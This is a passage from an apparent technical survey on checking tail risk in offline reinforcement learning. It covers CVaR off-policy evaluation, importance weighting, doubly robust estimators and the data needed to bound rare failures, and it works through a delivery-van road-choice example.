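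$$\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi},\qquad \Lambda=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_k\phi_k^\top+\lambda I$$

where $\phi$ lists the features of the action under consideration, $\phi_k$ those of the $k$th record at that step, and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. If each state and action has its own feature, this becomes $1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$, almost the same as before.

These assumptions are much stronger than those of a neural network. The features must be fixed in advance, and the rewards and transitions must be exactly linear in them. A neural network learns its features from the same limited records and may give a dangerous action nearly the same features as a safe one, in which case the formula would show good coverage where there is none.

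Even when the linear assumptions hold, the penalty that Wang and colleagues prescribe is too large to use. With ten features, eleven steps and dynamic CVaR at level 0.1, it keeps every first-step score at its minimum until there are about 200 million records of a given state and action. They report no experiments, and neither do Bahrami and colleagues. Bahrami and colleagues' proof also assumes that each recorded transition is an independent draw, but real records are usually whole episodes, in which one bad decision affects everything that follows.

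Practical algorithms replace the counts with disagreement between networks or penalties like CODAC's, and researchers tune how strongly these apply. The resulting policies score above the minimum, but the theorems no longer guarantee that the algorithms won't underestimate risk.

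## Checking tail risk before deployment

The theorems don't cover the neural-network methods, so someone has to check each learned policy before using it. The simplest test is to run the policy, but that risks the failures that offline learning was meant to avoid. Off-policy evaluation instead uses logged episodes to estimate how a different policy would perform. It can estimate CVaR and put confidence limits on it, but the limits are often too wide to show that a policy is safe.

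### Reweighting logged episodes

Importance weighting counts a logged episode more heavily if the new policy is more likely to produce it than the behaviour policy was. The weight of episode $i$ is

$$\rho_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}|s_{i,t})}{\pi_\beta(a_{i,t}|s_{i,t})}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_\beta$ the behaviour policy. As in the CVaR policy gradient, the environment's own probabilities drop out. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, use these weights to estimate the cumulative distribution of the return, which is the probability of a return of at most $z$:

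$$\hat F(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,\mathbb{1}\{R_i\le z\}$$

Here $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$. CVaR and other risk measures follow from the estimated distribution.

Suppose the van's log has 1,000 trips, including 100 on the fast road, and five of those 100 crashed. The new policy would take the fast road half the time, so each fast trip has a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$ and each slow trip a weight of about 0.56. The five crashes give an estimated crash probability of $25/1000=0.025$, which is correct. The estimated CVaR at level 0.1 is then −55. If six fast trips had crashed, the estimate would have been −78.

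The CVaR formula in Chandak and colleagues' main text applies only to continuous returns. For this policy it would give 200, which is higher than the return of any possible trip. The general formula in their appendix gives the correct value of −55.

The method assumes that the log records the probability of each action and that the behaviour policy sometimes took every action the new policy might take. Dispatch software could record these probabilities, but human drivers and doctors do not. An evaluator can estimate them from the log, but the estimates may be wrong if people acted on information missing from the log. For example, if drivers took the fast road only in good weather and nobody recorded the weather, the road will look safer than it is.

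### From an estimate to a guarantee

To get confidence limits, Chandak and colleagues pick several values of $z$ and bound the true probability of a return at or below each one. A cumulative distribution never decreases, so these limits also constrain the values in between and form a band around the whole curve. The upper edge of the band gives low returns the highest probability consistent with the band, so its CVaR is a lower confidence limit on the true CVaR. The same band also gives limits for the mean, the variance and other measures, and all of these limits hold at once.

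Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, give an explicit error bound for problems with a single decision per episode. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated distribution is off by at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{4w_{\max}\log(4/\delta)}{n}+2\sqrt{\frac{2w_2\log(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

at every return, provided that the evaluator caps the estimate at 1. Here $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight and $w_2$ the average squared weight in the log. If returns span a range of $D$, the error in CVaR is at most $D\varepsilon/\alpha$.

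For the van's 1,000 trips, this gives a 95% margin of about 2,000 points, although returns differ by at most 500. Cutting the margin to 50 points would take about a million trips. With 1,000 trips, the estimate's standard error is about 51 points, so the estimate is much more accurate than the bound guarantees. But an evaluator can't calculate that standard error exactly without knowing the crash rate, and estimating it from five crashes may give a poor result.

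Chandak and colleagues tested their method on simulated diabetes treatment, a recommender system and a navigation task. The bounds for CVaR and variance needed more data to tighten than the bound for the median. Bootstrapping, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the log, gave much tighter bounds, but it doesn't guarantee that they hold at the stated confidence level.

Some newer checks do not address the tail. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes confidence intervals for a policy's value as a "deployment gate". A narrow interval above the behaviour policy's value suggests that deployment is safe. This value is the mean return, so the fast road would pass with enough data. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) constructs intervals that should contain a new episode's return with a chosen probability. At 95%, an interval for the fast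 road could contain only the return of 100 and exclude the returns from every crash.

### Adding a model

A doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a model of the outcomes. It starts from the model's prediction for the new policy and adds the weighted difference between the logged outcomes and the model's predictions for them. The estimate is unbiased if the weights are right, even if the model is wrong.

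Huang and colleagues tested this by turning two classification datasets into decision problems. On the first, the doubly robust estimator needed about a tenth as much data as importance weighting to reach the same error. On the second, the model was poor at first, and the estimator did better only after about 1,000 examples. The model alone seemed to predict the overall distribution well there but gave poor estimates of risk.

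The correction removes noise caused by the behaviour policy's choice of actions, but not noise caused by the outcomes of those actions. In the van example, most of the noise comes from which fast trips happen to crash, so even a perfect model would reduce the standard error only from about 51 to 50.

### Long episodes

The weights become a much bigger problem when an episode has many decisions. Suppose the new policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy takes five times in six. Each step that matches the new policy multiplies the weight by 1.2, so an episode that matches for all 50 steps has a weight of $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100. Any episode that departs from the new policy once has a weight of zero.

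A log of 10,000 episodes would contain about one that matches the new policy throughout. That episode would supply 91% of the estimated distribution's total probability, so the estimated crash probability would be 91% if it ended in a crash and zero otherwise. There is also a one-in-three chance that no episode matches, in which case the log gives no estimate.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that, for large samples, every estimator has a worst-case error in CVaR of at least the order of

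$$\frac{D}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]}{n}}$$

where the expectation is over logged episodes. For episodes from the new policy itself, $\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$ is 1, and in the 50-step example it is about 9,100. Matching the precision of 1,000 fresh episodes would therefore take about 9 million logged ones. The proof builds its hard cases from one-step problems, however, so methods that exploit the structure of longer problems might do better.

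Their doubly robust estimator for longer problems applies the model's correction at every step. They tested it on episodes of up to 200 steps in a simulated diabetes task and in Cliffwalk, where an agent must cross a grid without slipping off a cliff. The estimator was more accurate than importance weighting for both the distribution and CVaR. With very little data, the model alone was sometimes even more accurate, but in Cliffwalk it predicted the worst outcomes poorly.

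The guarantee for this estimator is much weaker than its results. In the 50-step example, the guarantee would not rule out even the largest possible error with fewer than about 100 billion episodes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is conservative, because it allows for the worst possible model.

Other methods avoid whole-episode weights by learning from single transitions, like O-RAAC's critic, but they evaluate a fixed policy. *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (2025) develops this approach for whole return distributions. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) reports that its method can estimate the full distribution with the same sample size that conventional methods need to estimate only the mean.

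If the learned policy chose an unfamiliar action because its critic overestimated it, a second critic trained on the same log to evaluate the policy may overestimate that action too. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) notes that evaluation methods that train a critic also have settings, such as the network's design and learning rate, which the evaluator must somehow choose.

### Failures missing from the log

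Suppose 300 independent logged episodes contain no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

These limits apply only to the policy that produced the log. If the drivers took the fast road on 30 of the 300 trips, the limit for a policy that always takes it is about 9.5%. If they never took it, the log provides no limit. Importance weighting would estimate a crash probability of zero in the first case and have no trips to reweight in the second.

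The most cautious risk levels need the most data. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) includes a general CVaR bound that falls back on the worst possible outcome whenever

$$\alpha\le\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

At 95% confidence, 300 episodes give no information at levels below about 0.07, and level 0.01 requires about 15,000 episodes, even when they come from the policy being evaluated.

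Rejecting a dangerous policy takes less data than approving a safe one. At level 0.1, the fast road is better than the slow road only if its crash rate is below 0.8%. Five crashes in 100 fast trips are enough to rule that out. But even if the fast road never had a crash, it would take about 370 fast trips to show that its crash rate was below 0.8%.

### Where the failures come from

The main objection to the offline approach is that it still needs failures in its data. If careful drivers take the fast road on 1% of their trips, 10,000 trips will include only about five crashes. Recording the 100 crashes needed for a precise estimate would take about 200,000 trips. Less careful drivers would reach 100 crashes in fewer trips, but they would hurt more people per trip while the data was being collected.

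Offline learning is still useful despite this objection, because learning from crashes that have already happened causes no new ones, and the same log can help to evaluate many policies. But it helps most with activities that have a long and well-documented history of accidents, which a new drug or a new kind of robot does not have.

Accident reports can provide more examples of failure, but they often leave out trips without accidents. Fifty crash reports from the fast road could mean a crash rate of 5% over 1,000 trips or 0.05% over 100,000. The reports also describe how human drivers fail, and a learned policy may fail in other ways.

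Simulation can produce failures without harm, and importance weighting works much better when the evaluator can choose what to sample. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a small trial run to find the states and actions whose uncertain outcomes most affect the CVaR estimate, then samples those more often. In a Cliffwalk test, this reduced the mean squared error by 76% compared with running complete episodes for the same number of simulated steps. The trial run can miss a rare disaster, so a more cautious version also samples the states and actions that the policy visits often.

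*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of rare outputs from language models. The method alters a model's weights to make an event more common, then corrects for the change. In the paper's most verifiable tests, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities below one in ten million. But it measures only the randomness in the model's own actions, so for a van, the evaluator would also need to know how often a tyre bursts.

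A simulator's failure rates are only as reliable as the evidence behind them. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) points out that many simulators built from logs assume the environment does not change over time. If the log contains no crashes, whoever builds the simulator also has to add them and guess their probability.

Prior knowledge can fill some of the gap. Suppose experience on similar roads counts as 20 trips with one crash. After 30 clean trips on the fast road, the combined estimate is one crash in 50 trips, which gives a CVaR of 0 at level 0.1, so the slow road is better. If the earlier experience counted as 1,000 trips with one crash, the CVaR would be about 95, and the fast road would be better. Thirty trips are too few to tell which assumption is right.

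Pessimism avoids estimating the crash rate because it keeps the van on the road with the better record. This is probably the most practical response, but it does not prove the chosen road is safe. After 300 trips on the slow road without a crash, the crash rate could still be 1% and the CVaR at level 0.01 could be −400.

### Benchmarks and real use

Papers on offline reinforcement learning mostly avoid these problems by testing the learned policies in a simulator, as the O-RAAC, CODAC and 1R2R papers did. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* describes offline learning as promising for applications that have no perfect simulator, but policies for those applications cannot be tested this way.

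The algorithm that looks best can depend on how many policies researchers are able to try out. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses work by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, who measured how each algorithm's performance changed with that number. They concluded that simple imitation of the data outperformed all the other algorithms they tested.

Research on off-policy evaluation also depends on simulators, because ordinary logs don't show what would have happened after a different action. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) explains that researchers therefore use synthetic or partly synthetic problems with known answers. The logs in these tests also make evaluation unusually easy. Chandak and colleagues mostly collected theirs with an equal mixture of the new policy and random actions, which keeps the importance ratio at each step from exceeding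 2. A hospital wouldn't collect data this way, because it would have to treat patients at random half the time.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, concludes that off-policy evaluation can help choose between policies but cannot validate behaviour that the logs do not support. Even choosing the policy with the highest estimate introduces a bias. If 20 policies are equally good and their CVaR estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 51 points, the highest estimate will be about 95 points too high on average. Setting aside part of the log for a final check of the chosen policy can correct this, but if the log contains only five crashes, splitting it in half leaves two or three for that check.
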